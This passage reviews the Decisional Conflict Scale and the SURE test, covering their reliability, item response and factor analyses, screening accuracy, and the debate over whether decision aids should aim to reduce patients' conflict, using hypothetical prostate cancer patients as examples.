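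The scale also distinguished between groups expected to differ in decisional conflict. People who firmly intended to accept or decline the vaccine or screening scored lower than people who were unsure, and people who had accepted or refused the vaccine scored lower than people who had put off deciding. O'Connor puts the gap between those who make decisions and those who delay them at 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. This moderate to large difference is good evidence that the DCS measures decisional conflict.

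The evidence on knowledge was much weaker. People who scored higher on a knowledge test reported less conflict, but the correlation was only −0.16, so knowledge accounted for less than 3 percent of the variance in DCS scores. In the manual, O'Connor cites a correlation with knowledge as evidence of validity without giving its size. *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* ends with a call for tests on more difficult decisions, which was sensible because few people struggle to decide whether to get a flu vaccination.

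### Difficulty, discrimination and the support items

Alpha describes a whole scale. Item response theory examines each item separately, by modelling how the chance of a given answer changes with a person's level of the underlying trait, in this case decisional conflict. Researchers usually set the average person's level at 0 and count in standard deviations, so a person at 2 is very conflicted and a person at −2 is very settled. For an item with two possible answers,

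P(conflicted answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's level of conflict, *b* is the *difficulty* of the item and *a* is its *discrimination*. Difficulty is the level of conflict at which a person has an even chance of giving the conflicted answer. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises around this level. With five possible answers, there is a separate difficulty for each step from one answer to the next, so an item covers a range of difficulties. A good set of items covers the whole range of people, and each item distinguishes sharply between them.

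Pozzar and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the answers of 473 men with localized prostate cancer who had not yet begun treatment. They used the 12 items for undecided people. Most items performed well, with difficulties from about −2 to 2 and discrimination from 1.6 to 3.8 (values above 1.7 count as very high). Two of the three items on support performed poorly, with discrimination of 0.89 for having enough support from others and 0.68 for choosing without pressure.

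Suppose one man is half a standard deviation below the difficulty of a step and another is half a standard deviation above it. Under the formula, a discrimination of 3.8 gives them 13 and 87 percent chances of choosing the more conflicted answer, so their answers are a good way to tell them apart. With a discrimination of 0.68, the chances are 42 and 58 percent, and the answers are of very little help.

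The difficulties of these two items also ran from about −1 to above 4. At the upper end, a man would need to be more than four standard deviations more conflicted than average, which hardly anyone is, to have an even chance of giving the most conflicted answer. When the researchers reduced the five answers to three, agreement was the most likely answer at almost every level of conflict. Even badly torn men said they had enough support and were under no pressure. Brian would sincerely say the same, because a kind and confident recommendation doesn't feel like pressure.

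The support subscale was also inconsistent. Its alpha was 0.57 in this group, 0.40 when the researchers merged the answers, and 0.34 among 365 men in a second trial who filled in the 10-item version. The other subscales all reached at least 0.85. Other studies have found similar weakness. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Description of Decisional Conflict for Medical Treatment* gives a reliability of 0.51 for a Chinese version used in decisions about breast cancer surgery, and *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients* reports 0.42 among 95 patients. But in a Dutch mental health trial, *Effectiveness of a multi-facetted blended eHealth intervention during intake*, every subscale had an alpha of at least 0.77.

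Pozzar and colleagues treat the low alphas as a reason to doubt the subscale's validity. They also suggest that the alphas could be low because nearly everyone reported good support, which leaves little variation for the items to share. Another possible explanation is that the three items measure different things. A man with a devoted family may get plenty of support and a great deal of pressure from the same people, and neither has much to do with whether he has had enough medical advice. If so, the items are still worth asking individually, but their sum has no clear meaning.

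The items on knowing the benefits and knowing the risks and side effects of each option were the most informative. A man's position on the scale therefore depends more on how he rates his own knowledge than on any other answer, and Brian would get that rating wrong.

The model also shows how precise the scale is at different levels of decisional conflict. The standard error of a person's estimated level is about 1 divided by the square root of the information the items provide. For the 12-item version, information was between 13 and 20 at levels from −2 to 3, which gives errors of 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations. For the 10-item version, information was between 5 and 15 over a narrower range, from −1.5 to 1.5, which gives errors of 0.26 to 0.45. Outside that range, the 10-item version provided almost no information. It is therefore poor at distinguishing fairly settled people from very settled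 ones, although differences between the two groups of men could explain part of the contrast between the versions.

### One quantity or five

Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. If the DCS measures five different things, each subscale should have its own factor, and the factors should be reasonably distinct.

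Naye and colleagues found that a five-factor model met only two of their four criteria for good fit. The larger problem was that every pair of factors correlated above 0.85, so any two subscales shared at least 72 percent of their variance. They advise using only the total score. In *Measurement Properties and Cross-Cultural Invariance of the French Decisional Conflict Scale*, Naye, Sasseville and colleagues reached a similar result with 270 French speakers from the same survey. The five-factor model fitted the data, but the factors were again hard to tell apart.

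Other researchers have divided the items differently. The Hong Kong version combines feeling informed and values clarity into one six-item subscale. The study of surrogate decision makers has three subscales, for information and values, effectiveness, and uncertainty. The lung cancer study combines support with effectiveness. In *Validating care and treatment scenarios for measuring decisional conflict*, however, the expected four factors of the 10-item version fitted older adults' answers in three scenarios.

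Chen and colleagues found a single factor among 205 Taiwanese caregivers, with an alpha of 0.98, which they acknowledge may be so high because the items overlap. They also report that caregivers' preparedness and the quality of the decision process together explained 68 percent of the variation in conflict. But they measured preparedness partly by how informed and supported caregivers felt, and their conflict scale covers the same feelings, so some of this relationship comes from overlap between the questionnaires.

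The dispute matters because the DCS can distinguish Colin from Derek only if people can report feeling well informed and uncertain at the same time. Among Pozzar and colleagues' undecided men, the correlations between subscales were only 0.44 to 0.71. These figures are not directly comparable with Naye and colleagues', which come from factor analysis and so are corrected for random error. Still, the men averaged 52 on the uncertainty subscale and 38 on the informed subscale, so many of them seemed to distinguish the two. People looking back on a decision may instead give every item the same rating, depending on whether they now think it went well.

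### What the scale predicts

O'Connor's manual links each "unit increase" in the score to patients being 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay a decision, 5 times more likely to regret it and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. These figures come from Sun's *Predicting downstream effects of high decisional conflict* (2005), an unpublished University of Ottawa master's thesis that pooled data on individual patients from 10 clinical trials.

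Neither the manual nor the thesis abstract defines the unit. A plausible unit is one point on the 1 to 5 scale, which equals 25 points out of 100, the difference between agreeing with every item and giving the middle answer to every item. On that reading, each point out of 100 would raise the odds of changing one's mind by about 18 percent. The unit can hardly be one point out of 100, because if each of those points multiplied the odds by 59, a ten-point difference would multiply them by more than 10^17.

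The figures are also odds ratios, which are not the same as "times more likely". The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 10 percent of people at one score change their mind, their odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 59 gives 59 to 9, a probability of 87 percent, which is less than nine times the original 10 percent.

Sun's figure of 59 applies only to people who moved away from the status quo, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 861. For people who gave up an active treatment, the odds ratio was 3.4 (interval 1.4 to 8). The manual reports only the larger figure and applies it to changing one's mind in general. The result for delay was 23.8 (interval 4.7 to 121.5), so the link with delay is probably real and may well be strong, but its size is too uncertain to quote with confidence.

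The figure for knowledge comes from the subscale for feeling informed, not from the total score. Sun warns that low scores on this subscale "do not guarantee the patient is well informed" and advises clinicians to check patients' understanding with follow-up questions. In the manual, O'Connor's summary of the thesis omits this warning.

Predicting delay is also different from showing that a decision was good. People who say they are unsure what to choose are likely to put off choosing, and people who do not expect to stick with a decision are more likely to abandon it, which confirms that they meant what they said. But Colin might delay because he has understood how closely balanced his options are, while Brian would go ahead with surgery on schedule. A patient who stops a treatment may be correcting a mistake. Regret is closer to a judgement on the decision, but it also depends on the outcome,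 so a patient can regret a careful choice after bad luck.

### When people fill it in

*Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (Garvelink, Boland and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 394 articles published between 1995 and March 2015. Researchers used the DCS to evaluate decision support in 238 studies. Most studies did not report when in the decision process people filled in the scale, and the reviewers point out that this makes the scores difficult to interpret.

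A score of 20 could come from a man who heard about his cancer that morning and assumes surgery is the only option, from one who has just finished comparing three treatments, or from one who had his operation a year ago. These cases can't be told apart by the score alone. In a Chilean test of the 10-item version, for example, scores distinguished women who were actively deliberating from a second group, which, according to O'Connor, combined women who had already chosen with women who were not considering the options.

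Researchers can record the stage of decision-making separately with a single question. In the protocol for a German trial, *Evaluation of two evidence-based decision aids for female BRCA1/2 mutation carriers*, women with a genetic variant that raises their cancer risk report whether they have not yet thought about the options, are considering them, are close to choosing or have already chosen. They answer this question at the same three points as the DCS, so the researchers can tell whether a low score came before a woman had considered her options or after she had chosen.

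## The SURE test and other short measures of certainty

The DCS takes too long for most consultations, so O'Connor and her colleague Légaré reduced it to four yes/no questions. O'Connor and Légaré (2008), in *The SURE Test*, label them so that the initials spell the name:

| Label | Question |
|---|---|
| **S**ure of myself | Do you feel sure about the best choice for you? |
| **U**nderstanding information | Do you know the benefits and risks of each option? |
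| **R**isk–benefit ratio | Are you clear about which benefits and risks matter most to you? |
| **E**ncouragement | Do you have enough support and advice to make a choice? |

Each "yes" scores 1 and each "no" scores 0, so a higher score means less conflict, whereas a higher score on the DCS means more. A total of 4 means no decisional conflict, and 3 or less is a positive result for decisional conflict. Colin, who finds two treatments almost equally good, would probably answer "no" only to the first question and score 3. Derek, who has avoided the leaflets, might score 1. Alan and Brian would both score 4.

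A "no" is most useful when it leads to help. *The SURE test* (O'Connor and Légaré, 2008), on Université Laval's Decision Box website, suggests ways a clinician can help a patient who does not know the benefits and risks: go through the information again, propose that the patient write a list of questions, or point to other sources such as a library or a counsellor. A "yes" gives the clinician no reason to do any of this, so Brian would go home without hearing about radiotherapy.

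NHS England distributes a form that uses O'Connor and Légaré's questions for a different purpose. Patients fill it in after the decision to show how they feel about "the decision we collectively made". They can enter the clinician's name but are told to leave out their own, so nobody can trace a "no" to the patient who needs help. Clinicians could still use the totals to see how their patients tend to feel when they leave.

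### The first validation

O'Connor and Légaré's team first tried the questions on two groups, and O'Connor summarizes the results in her manual. One group was 123 French-speaking pregnant women considering prenatal screening. The other was 1,474 English-speaking patients whose clinics had referred them to a video decision aid about one of eight conditions, including prostate cancer and hip arthritis.

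Cronbach's alpha was 0.54 for the women and 0.65 for the patients. The manual also gives 0.86 for the patients, but this is probably a copying error. A few pages earlier, it gives the same figure for the 10-item DCS, which 63 women had completed. The same sentence about scores changing after a video and again after counselling follows the figure in both places. The 1,474 patients could not have shown such a change, because they answered the SURE questions only once, after the video.

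An alpha of 0.65 is low, but the four questions are meant to cover different things. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which may have happened with the support items of the DCS. Among the pregnant women, 98 percent said they had enough support and advice, so their answers to that question correlated at only 0.07 with the total. Removing the question raised alpha for this group to 0.61.

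The patients also reported whether they had chosen a treatment:

| SURE score | Number of patients | Had not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 981 | 4% |
| 3 | 272 | 34% |
| 2 | 147 | 41% |
| 1 | 54 | 46% |
| 0 | 20 | 35% |

The proportion of patients who had made a choice differs greatly between scores of 4 and 3, which supports treating a single "no" as a positive result. Below 3, further "no" answers have little connection with whether a patient had chosen, although the figure for a score of 0 comes from only 20 people. Most patients with a positive result had made a choice, so the test also identifies people who have decided, who may, for example, have settled on an operation but still feel that they need more advice.

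However, the comparison is fairly easy to pass. As with the DCS, people first tick the option they prefer or "unsure", and those who have just ticked "unsure" are unlikely to say they feel sure about the best choice for them. Some of the difference between scores of 4 and 3 therefore comes from people answering nearly the same question consistently.

The answers to the individual questions are more informative than the totals. Of the 204 patients with prostate cancer, 96 percent said they knew the benefits and risks of each option, and 90 percent were clear about which mattered most to them, but only 59 percent felt sure. Even if everyone who felt uninformed or unclear was also unsure, at least 27 percent of the group felt informed and clear but unsure. These men resemble Colin, and more information might not have helped them. A total of 3 would not distinguish them from men who felt sure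 but lacked support.

The question about benefits and risks, by contrast, barely distinguished between patients. In each of the eight conditions, between 89 and 99 percent answered "yes". They had all just been sent a video on the subject, so many of them may have been right, but the SURE test doesn't measure what patients actually know.

### Screening patients with respiratory infections

*Validation of SURE, a Four-Item Clinical Checklist for Detecting Decisional Conflict* (Ferron Parayre, Labrecque and colleagues, 2014) compared the SURE test with the DCS in patients with acute respiratory infections who had just seen a doctor about whether to take antibiotics. The researchers counted a DCS score above 37.5 as clinically significant conflict and tested how well SURE's four questions identified the patients who had it.

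Of 712 patients, 654 completed both questionnaires, and 5.2 percent of these, or 34 people, were in conflict according to the DCS. *Screening for decisional conflict in clinical practice*, a short account of the same study, gives a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 89.8 percent. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of patients:

| | In conflict on the DCS | Not in conflict on the DCS | Total |
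|---|---|---|---|
| **SURE score of 3 or less** | 32 | 63 | 95 |
| **SURE score of 4** | 2 | 557 | 559 |
| **Total** | 34 | 620 | 654 |

The test identified nearly all the patients in conflict, but about two in three of its positive results were false. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct, was 32 / 95, or 34 percent. This value was low because only 34 patients were in conflict, so a 10 percent error rate among the other 620 produced more positive results than a 94 percent detection rate among those 34. The *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are correct, was 557 / 559, or 99.6 percent.

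The *likelihood ratio* of a positive result makes it possible to estimate what would happen in other clinics. It is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, and

odds of conflict after a positive result = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result was 9.26. The odds of conflict before the test were 34 to 620, or 0.055. Multiplying them by 9.26 gives odds of 0.51, or a probability of 34 percent. If half the patients in a clinic were in conflict, the odds before the test would be 1, and a positive result would raise the probability to about 90 percent, assuming the test's error rates stayed the same.

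False alarms do little harm in a consultation, where they mainly lead to a few minutes of unnecessary conversation. They matter more when researchers use the test to count conflicted people. In this study, the SURE test would have put the share at 95 out of 654, or 14.5 percent, almost three times the DCS figure. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making*, a review of aids for breast cancer screening, groups the two instruments under one outcome because they are validated and negatively correlated. It reports their results differently, as numbers of women in conflict for the SURE test and average scores for the DCS. That is sensible, because the correlation of −0.45 that Ferron Parayre and colleagues found still allows a great deal of disagreement about individuals.

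The sensitivity estimate is based on only 34 people, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 79 to 99 percent. Ferron Parayre's (2013) master's thesis on the same patients, *Le dépistage du conflit décisionnel chez les patients en soins primaires*, gives the specificity as 85.2 percent, but the later figure of 89.8 percent is almost certainly correct. A specificity of 85.2 percent would mean about 92 false positives and 124 positive results in all, whereas only 98 patients scored 3 or less, including some who did not finish the DCS.

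### Screening parents

The SURE test performed very differently when parents were deciding about their child's health. *SURE Test Accuracy for Decisional Conflict Screening among Parents Making Decisions* (Boland, Légaré and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the DCS in 185 parents in primary care. Specificity was 96 percent, but sensitivity was 32 percent, so the four questions missed about two thirds of the parents the DCS identified as conflicted. Boland and colleagues conclude that a clinician cannot rely on a negative result to rule out conflict.

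A negative result also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of conflicted people whom the test misses divided by the specificity. It was 0.07 for the patients with infections and 0.7 for the parents. Suppose a clinician thinks someone has a 10 percent chance of being in conflict, and the person then answers "yes" to all four questions. The chance falls below 1 percent with a ratio of 0.07 but only to about 7 percent with a ratio of 0.7, in which case the clinician has learned very little.

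Part of the explanation may be that hardly any of the parents were conflicted. Their average DCS score was 4.2 out of 100, and at least three quarters scored 4 on the SURE test. With an average that low, at most 31 of the 185 parents could have scored 25 or above on the DCS, and at most 20 above 37.5. The sensitivity therefore depends on the answers of a small group.

The choice of DCS threshold could also make a large difference. A parent who agrees with every DCS item scores exactly 25, and would naturally answer "yes" to all four SURE questions. The SURE test misses this parent if a researcher counts 25 as conflict, but its result is correct if the threshold is 37.5.

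The SURE test has remained in use with parents. *Reducing COVID-19 Vaccine Decisional Conflict in Parents of 5–11-Year-Old Children in Australia* used it as the primary outcome in an uncontrolled study, in which parents answered the questions before and after viewing a decision support tool. The researchers classed a change from "no" to "yes" as positive and a change from "yes" to "no" as negative. But a parent who had felt well informed might learn of a new risk from the tool and honestly change her answer to "no". The tool would have corrected her mistake about how much she knew, but the researchers would have classed the change as negative.

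### One self-report checked against another

Both comparisons used another questionnaire about the same feelings as the standard for a correct result. Ferron Parayre's patients answered the SURE questions immediately before the DCS, which contains very similar ones. Someone who has just said that she knows the benefits and risks of each option is likely to say so again a minute later. This probably makes the two instruments agree more than they would if patients filled them in at separate times, but a long gap would also have caused problems because decisional conflict can change quickly.

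A sensitivity of 94 percent therefore means that 94 percent of the people who reported conflict on the longer scale also reported it on the SURE test. If Brian and Colin had been in the study, the researchers would have counted Brian as a true negative and Colin, probably, as a true positive.

To find out whether the SURE test detects poor decisions, researchers would have to compare its results with, for example, people's knowledge of the options or whether their choices fit their values, rather than with reports of how they feel. The studies of patients with infections and of parents did not make this kind of comparison, nor were they meant to.

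### What other short measures ask

Researchers often give people the SURE test or the DCS along with other short questionnaires. Most of these also rely on people's judgements of themselves, but about different things.

The Preparation for Decision Making scale measures how useful people found a decision aid. It has 10 items and a total score from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean people felt better prepared to decide. In *Evaluating the feasibility of conducting a trial using a patient decision aid*, patients considering an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, completed the scale at the two-week follow-up, after their consultation with a specialist. Only patients who had received the aid completed it, so there was no control group for comparison. People can also find an aid very helpful because it confirmed what they already wanted.

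People who have already made a decision use the Satisfaction with Decision scale to rate how satisfied they are with it, including whether they think it was well informed and fits their values. The scale therefore overlaps heavily with the effective decision subscale of the DCS. COMRADE, a questionnaire for judging how well clinicians communicate risks, measures both satisfaction with that communication and confidence in the resulting decision. The Decision Self-Efficacy Scale measures people's belief that they can take part in the decision, for example by getting the facts, asking questions and saying what they want. Someone could score high without having done any of these things.

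A single question is even quicker. The first SURE question could measure certainty alone, and some researchers ask people to rate how sure they are on a numbered scale. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a trial in Hong Kong with people choosing between face-to-face and online therapy for depression, added a single question about how far they had got in deciding. Its six answers range from not having started to think about the choices to having decided and being unlikely to change one's mind. The answer to a single question is easier to interpret than a total score that combines several feelings, but one careless answer can change the whole result, and researchers cannot calculate an alpha for it.

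A few measures cover what happened in the consultation. *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument*, a study of lung cancer screening, used four questions on whether the healthcare provider had discussed the options, advantages and disadvantages, and had asked for the patient's preferences. The researchers also used the SURE test and analysed some of its questions individually because each covers something different.

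If Brian filled in all of these after agreeing to surgery, he might answer as follows:

| Measure | What people report | Brian's likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| SURE test | Feeling sure, informed, clear and supported | "Yes" to all four questions |
| Preparation for Decision Making | How well a decision aid prepared them | None, as he had no decision aid |
| Satisfaction with Decision | Satisfaction with the choice they made | Very satisfied |
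| COMRADE | Satisfaction with communication, and confidence in the decision | Satisfied and confident |
| Decision self-efficacy | Belief that they can take part in the decision | Probably high |
| Single rating of certainty | How sure they are | Very sure |
| Questions about the consultation | What the clinician discussed and asked | Nobody asked about his preferences |

Only the questions about the consultation would be likely to reveal a problem, because Brian can remember that the surgeon never asked what mattered to him even if he does not realize what he lacks. These questions have weaknesses too. People forget parts of a consultation, and a patient may have learned about his options elsewhere. A surgeon can also mention every option and ask about preferences without the patient thinking any harder. Still, a short questionnaire can reveal more about how someone decided if it asks about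 events as well as feelings.

### Clear about a view, or convinced that it is correct

A patient who says yes when asked if he is sure about surgery might mean that he knows he wants it, or that he thinks it is the right choice. *Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) distinguishes these two kinds of certainty about attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of things. *Attitude clarity* is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and *attitude correctness* is the sense that the attitude is correct or valid.

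They reported four experiments. In Experiment 1, they ran a factor analysis on people's answers about certainty and found that clarity and correctness were distinct. In Experiment 2, expressing an attitude repeatedly increased clarity. In Experiment 3, feedback that many others shared their attitude increased people's sense of correctness. In Experiment 4, clarity and correctness each separately helped people resist messages that argued against their view.

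Each of these effects was limited to one kind of certainty. Prislin (2012) notes in *Populism vs. elitism* that consensus left clarity unchanged, and explains that people who share a view with others can feel correct without knowing clearly what their own attitude is. Repeated expression increased clarity but not correctness.

Both kinds of certainty could affect a decisional conflict score. Brian's surgeon has assured him that an operation is the sensible choice, which may convince him that it is correct, much as agreement from other people would. Alan has explained his preference to two doctors and his wife, and each explanation may have made it feel clearer to him. He also learned things in those conversations, but the experiment suggests that he might have felt somewhat clearer even if he had only repeated himself. The same could happen to study participants who complete the DCS several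 times, since each time they begin by stating which option they prefer.

Feedback about a person's values can have a similar effect even when it is invented. In *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), psychologists asked 190 students to read an editorial against civil rights policies and write down their thoughts. A computer then gave some students a made-up score of 2 out of 10, and others a 9, supposedly showing how far these thoughts came from their important values. A control group received no score. Average clarity, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 6.36 among students with the high score, 5.57 among those with the low score and 5.59 in the control group. The three groups' attitudes to the policies did not differ.

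The researchers concluded that the feedback affected clarity and not correctness, but their evidence for this contrast is weaker. Average correctness was also highest among students with the high score, at 5.57, compared with 5.18 for the low score and 4.92 in the control group. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but that does not show that there was no effect. The clarity result matters more for decisional conflict scales. The students felt clearer because they received feedback from a machine that their thoughts reflected their values, although the machine had analysed nothing. A patient given the same kind of reassurance might well report better values clarity without having weighed any harms or benefits.

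The same paper cites research in which speakers became clearer about their attitudes when someone listened to them well, but no more convinced that those attitudes were correct. Listening to a patient may help him work out what he thinks, and it is valuable for other reasons, but a rise in clarity after a sympathetic conversation is not enough to show that he has worked it out.

Rucker (2014) makes the more general point that attempts to persuade people can change how certain they are of an attitude without changing the attitude itself. Researchers would miss this effect if they recorded only which treatment patients preferred, and might mistake it for the result of careful thought if they recorded only how certain patients were. Asking patients separately how clear they are about their preference and how confident they are that it is right would at least help show which kind of certainty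 had changed.

Greater certainty also does not always make a view harder to change. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports three experiments that compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, which combine positive and negative evaluations of the same thing. Increasing people's certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but ambivalent attitudes less resistant. Colin is ambivalent about surgery. If a decision aid made him more certain of his mixed feelings, he might report better values clarity, but the next confident adviser might sway him more easily.

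## Should a decision aid try to lower conflict?

Researchers who evaluate decision aids usually count a lower DCS score as an improvement. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients*, a meta-analysis of trials with cancer patients, treats reduced conflict as a benefit of the aids alongside greater knowledge. The reasoning behind this practice runs roughly as follows:

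1. Decisional conflict is distressing and delays action.
2. Part of it comes from gaps that other people can help to fill, such as missing information, unclear values or a lack of support.
3. The DCS detects those gaps.
4. An aid that lowers the score has therefore helped the patient to decide.

The premises are all partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A score can fall even when no gap has closed, and it can stay the same or rise when several have.

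### Distress and delay

O'Connor's signs of decisional conflict include distress and physical tension while deciding. This distress harms patients, so relieving it is worthwhile. But false reassurance can bring the same relief as accurate information. A surgeon could calm Colin, who is torn between surgery and surveillance, by telling him falsely that the operation almost never causes incontinence. That would lower his conflict score but make his decision worse. Researchers who want to know whether an aid reduces distress can measure anxiety and report any reduction as a separate benefit.

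Delay is harmful when the condition worsens or an option disappears in the meantime. It is much less harmful when doctors are willing to monitor the cancer anyway, and a few weeks' delay gave Alan time to see two specialists. Ending a delay also tends to favour some options over others. People who put off deciding about an operation do not have it, so an aid that hurries them will probably lead to more operations, which is good only if the operations suit them.

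### The case for dropping the goal

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, argued that the goal of reducing decisional conflict is "conceptually untenable" and that developers should give it up. In their view, judging an aid by conflict assumes that conflict is bad and harms decision making, yet proper deliberation about outcomes and personal goals may increase it. Andrew Vickers repeated this argument in a 2017 editorial, and Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie revived it in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality* (2018).

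A decision aid is supposed to make people deliberate, and people who deliberate may discover that every option threatens something they care about. If the aid must also lower their conflict, it has to either end their deliberation before they discover this or persuade them afterwards that it isn't true.

This objection does not quite show that lowering conflict is an untenable goal. Many worthwhile goals compete, as thorough examinations and short waiting times do in a hospital. A defender could keep lower conflict as a goal but give good deliberation priority when the two are incompatible. The objection is much stronger against using the score as evidence that people deliberated well, because an aid that showed patients a real difficulty they had missed would then be rated worse for doing so. Nelson and colleagues need to claim only that deliberation sometimes produces conflict, not that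 vigilance, Janis and Mann's term for careful search and appraisal, always requires it.

### What help can remove

The scale's developers can reasonably reply that they never meant to remove all uncertainty. They target only the part that comes from causes OHRI calls "potentially modifiable", and an aid should not try to reduce the rest.

Other people can clearly provide information and support, but it is harder for them to help with values. Nelson and colleagues also doubted whether decision aids, as designed so far, could or should clarify people's values. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) give some of the reasons in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, using the example of a man who must choose between watchful waiting and removal of the prostate. He has to predict how he would feel about living with impotence or incontinence without having experienced either, and people predict such feelings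 poorly because they underestimate how well they will adapt. Patients on dialysis, for example, report a better quality of life than people without a chronic illness expect. Stated preferences also shift with the wording of the question, so an exercise meant to discover the man's values may partly create them.

He could therefore finish the exercise very clear about a forecast that is wrong. This is a reason to improve such exercises, perhaps by including accounts from men who have lived with the side effects, rather than to leave him to guess without help. But it also means that a fall in the score for unclear values is weak evidence that a gap has closed.

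### Whether the total can isolate the remediable part

Suppose that Colin fills in the 12 items for undecided people before and after he uses a good decision aid. At first he has read little and leans towards surgery. The aid explains the treatments and helps him see what he cares about, and he finds that surgery and surveillance are almost equally good for him. He gives the same answer to all three items within each subscale:

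| Subscale | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 50 | 25 |
| Values clarity | 50 | 25 |
| Support | 25 | 25 |
| Uncertainty | 25 | 75 |
| **Total** | **37.5** | **37.5** |

The aid has narrowed two of the gaps it was designed to fill, but his total score has not changed. Suppose a second aid gives him the same information but exaggerates the case for surgery, so that he stays as sure as he was. His uncertainty score remains at 25 and his total falls to 25. In a trial that compared the two aids by total score, the misleading one would appear better by 12.5 points.

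Kaltoft and colleagues call this a "false clarity" bias. An aid that correctly tells a patient that his options are closely balanced scores worse on the three uncertainty items than one that hides this. They consider the SURE test worse because its question about feeling sure makes up a quarter of the total, compared with 3 of the 16 items on the full DCS.

In 20 trials from the 2017 edition of a large review of decision aids, uncertainty was the highest of the five subscales in 18 of the groups that used an aid and 12 of the groups that received usual care. On average, the uncertainty score was 46 percent higher than the mean of the other four subscales in the aid groups, and 22 percent higher in the usual-care groups.

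The important finding is that the gap between uncertainty and the other subscales was wider among people who used an aid, since a subscale that is equally high in both groups doesn't affect the comparison between them. If the other subscales averaged 30 with usual care and 22 with an aid, those percentages would put uncertainty at 36.6 and 32.1. Uncertainty would then be 4.5 points lower with an aid, the other subscales 8 points lower, and the total about 7.3 points lower. On these figures, including the uncertainty items makes a typical aid look slightly less effective. Kaltoft and colleagues' objection in principle is stronger than their evidence that the effect is large in practice.

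However, averages can hide trials where the problem is serious. In 5 of the 20 trials, uncertainty was higher with the aid than without it, and in 3 of those 5, people who used the aid also felt better informed. We would expect this if some aids taught people that their options were more evenly matched than they had thought. Some of these reversals could also be due to chance, since differences between groups in a single trial are often unreliable.

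*Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* reports a similar pattern. Patients' total scores fell steeply after counselling whether or not they used the aid, and the aid made no difference to the total (adjusted effect −0.05 points, 95% confidence interval −2.57 to 2.47). Yet the adjusted uncertainty score was 6.48 points higher with the aid. The aid may have made patients more aware of a difficult choice, but this is far from certain, because the analysis included only 23 patients with the aid and 51 with usual care, and before adjustment uncertainty was lower with the aid.

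One remedy is to leave out the uncertainty items. Both of Colin's aids in the example would then score 25, so the misleading aid would lose its advantage, though no one could tell from the score that it was misleading. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) consortium, which sets standards for these tools, takes a similar approach. Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, quote its advice to measure the decision process partly with the subscales for feeling uninformed and unclear about values. The consortium assesses the quality of the choice separately, by testing what patients know and whether their treatment matches their goals. Nelson and colleagues' objection is much weaker against this practice than against a total score.

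The remedy works only if people answer the subscales separately. The undecided men in Pozzar and colleagues' study seemed to do so, but in Naye and colleagues' survey of Canadians with chronic pain, the subscales were too closely related to tell apart. In a group like that, a general feeling of certainty could also lower the score for feeling uninformed, and false clarity would return.

Kaltoft and colleagues want to replace the DCS. They distinguish a *reflective* measure, whose items are all signs of one underlying state, from a *formative* one, whose items together make up the thing measured, as pain and mobility make up health-related quality of life. They regard decision quality as formative, so someone has to choose how much each item counts. They think the patient should choose, and their own instrument, MyDecisionQuality, lets patients set the weights.

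This is a reasonable way to respect what patients want from a decision. It would not help Brian, who agreed to surgery on the spot, because he would rate himself highly whatever the weights. Dowie and colleagues prefer to exclude any objective test of knowledge, though such a test would be the most obvious way to check his ratings. They admit that their preferences are no more neutral than those of the consortium they criticize.

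### When doubt fits the decision

In a letter replying to Vickers, which Kaltoft and colleagues quote, Anita Misra-Hebert and Michael Kattan agreed that rational decisions may involve conflict, but argued that "it should be a temporary state that eventually leads to certainty". That certainty could come from careful thought or a doctor's clear recommendation. In *Response re*, Vickers (2017) took their main point to be that conflict is a problematic measure only in the short term.

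Kaltoft and colleagues object that this leaves no room for a toss-up, in which two options are still equally or almost equally good for a patient after he has considered everything. They are right that a doctor shouldn't create false certainty in such a patient. But Misra-Hebert and Kattan's position is more plausible if the certainty is about what to do rather than which option is better. Colin could accept that he has two good options, choose surveillance because he has to choose something, and feel quite settled. If he is unlikely to find that one is much better, further deliberation is not worth much to him, and an aid could relieve him by explaining this.

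The DCS would still score some of his honest answers as conflict. He could now agree that he feels sure about what to choose, but he would disagree that the decision is easy or that he is clear about which choice is best for him. His uncertainty score would be 58.3, although he has nothing left to work out.

Suppose Brian's wife persuades him to look at a decision aid before his operation, and he reads for the first time about incontinence and radiotherapy. He becomes less sure. OHRI counts unrealistic expectations among the modifiable causes of uncertainty, but an unrealistic expectation kept Brian certain until the aid corrected it. He may also rate himself as less informed than before, because he has learned how much he did not know. Dropping the uncertainty items, which protects Colin's honest aid from a penalty, would not protect Brian's.

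Waiting would help more here. If Brian goes on to compare the treatments, his score should fall again, and a researcher who measured it a month later would not count the temporary rise against the aid. A low score then would still be ambiguous, since he might have ignored the leaflet and had the operation without comparing the treatments.

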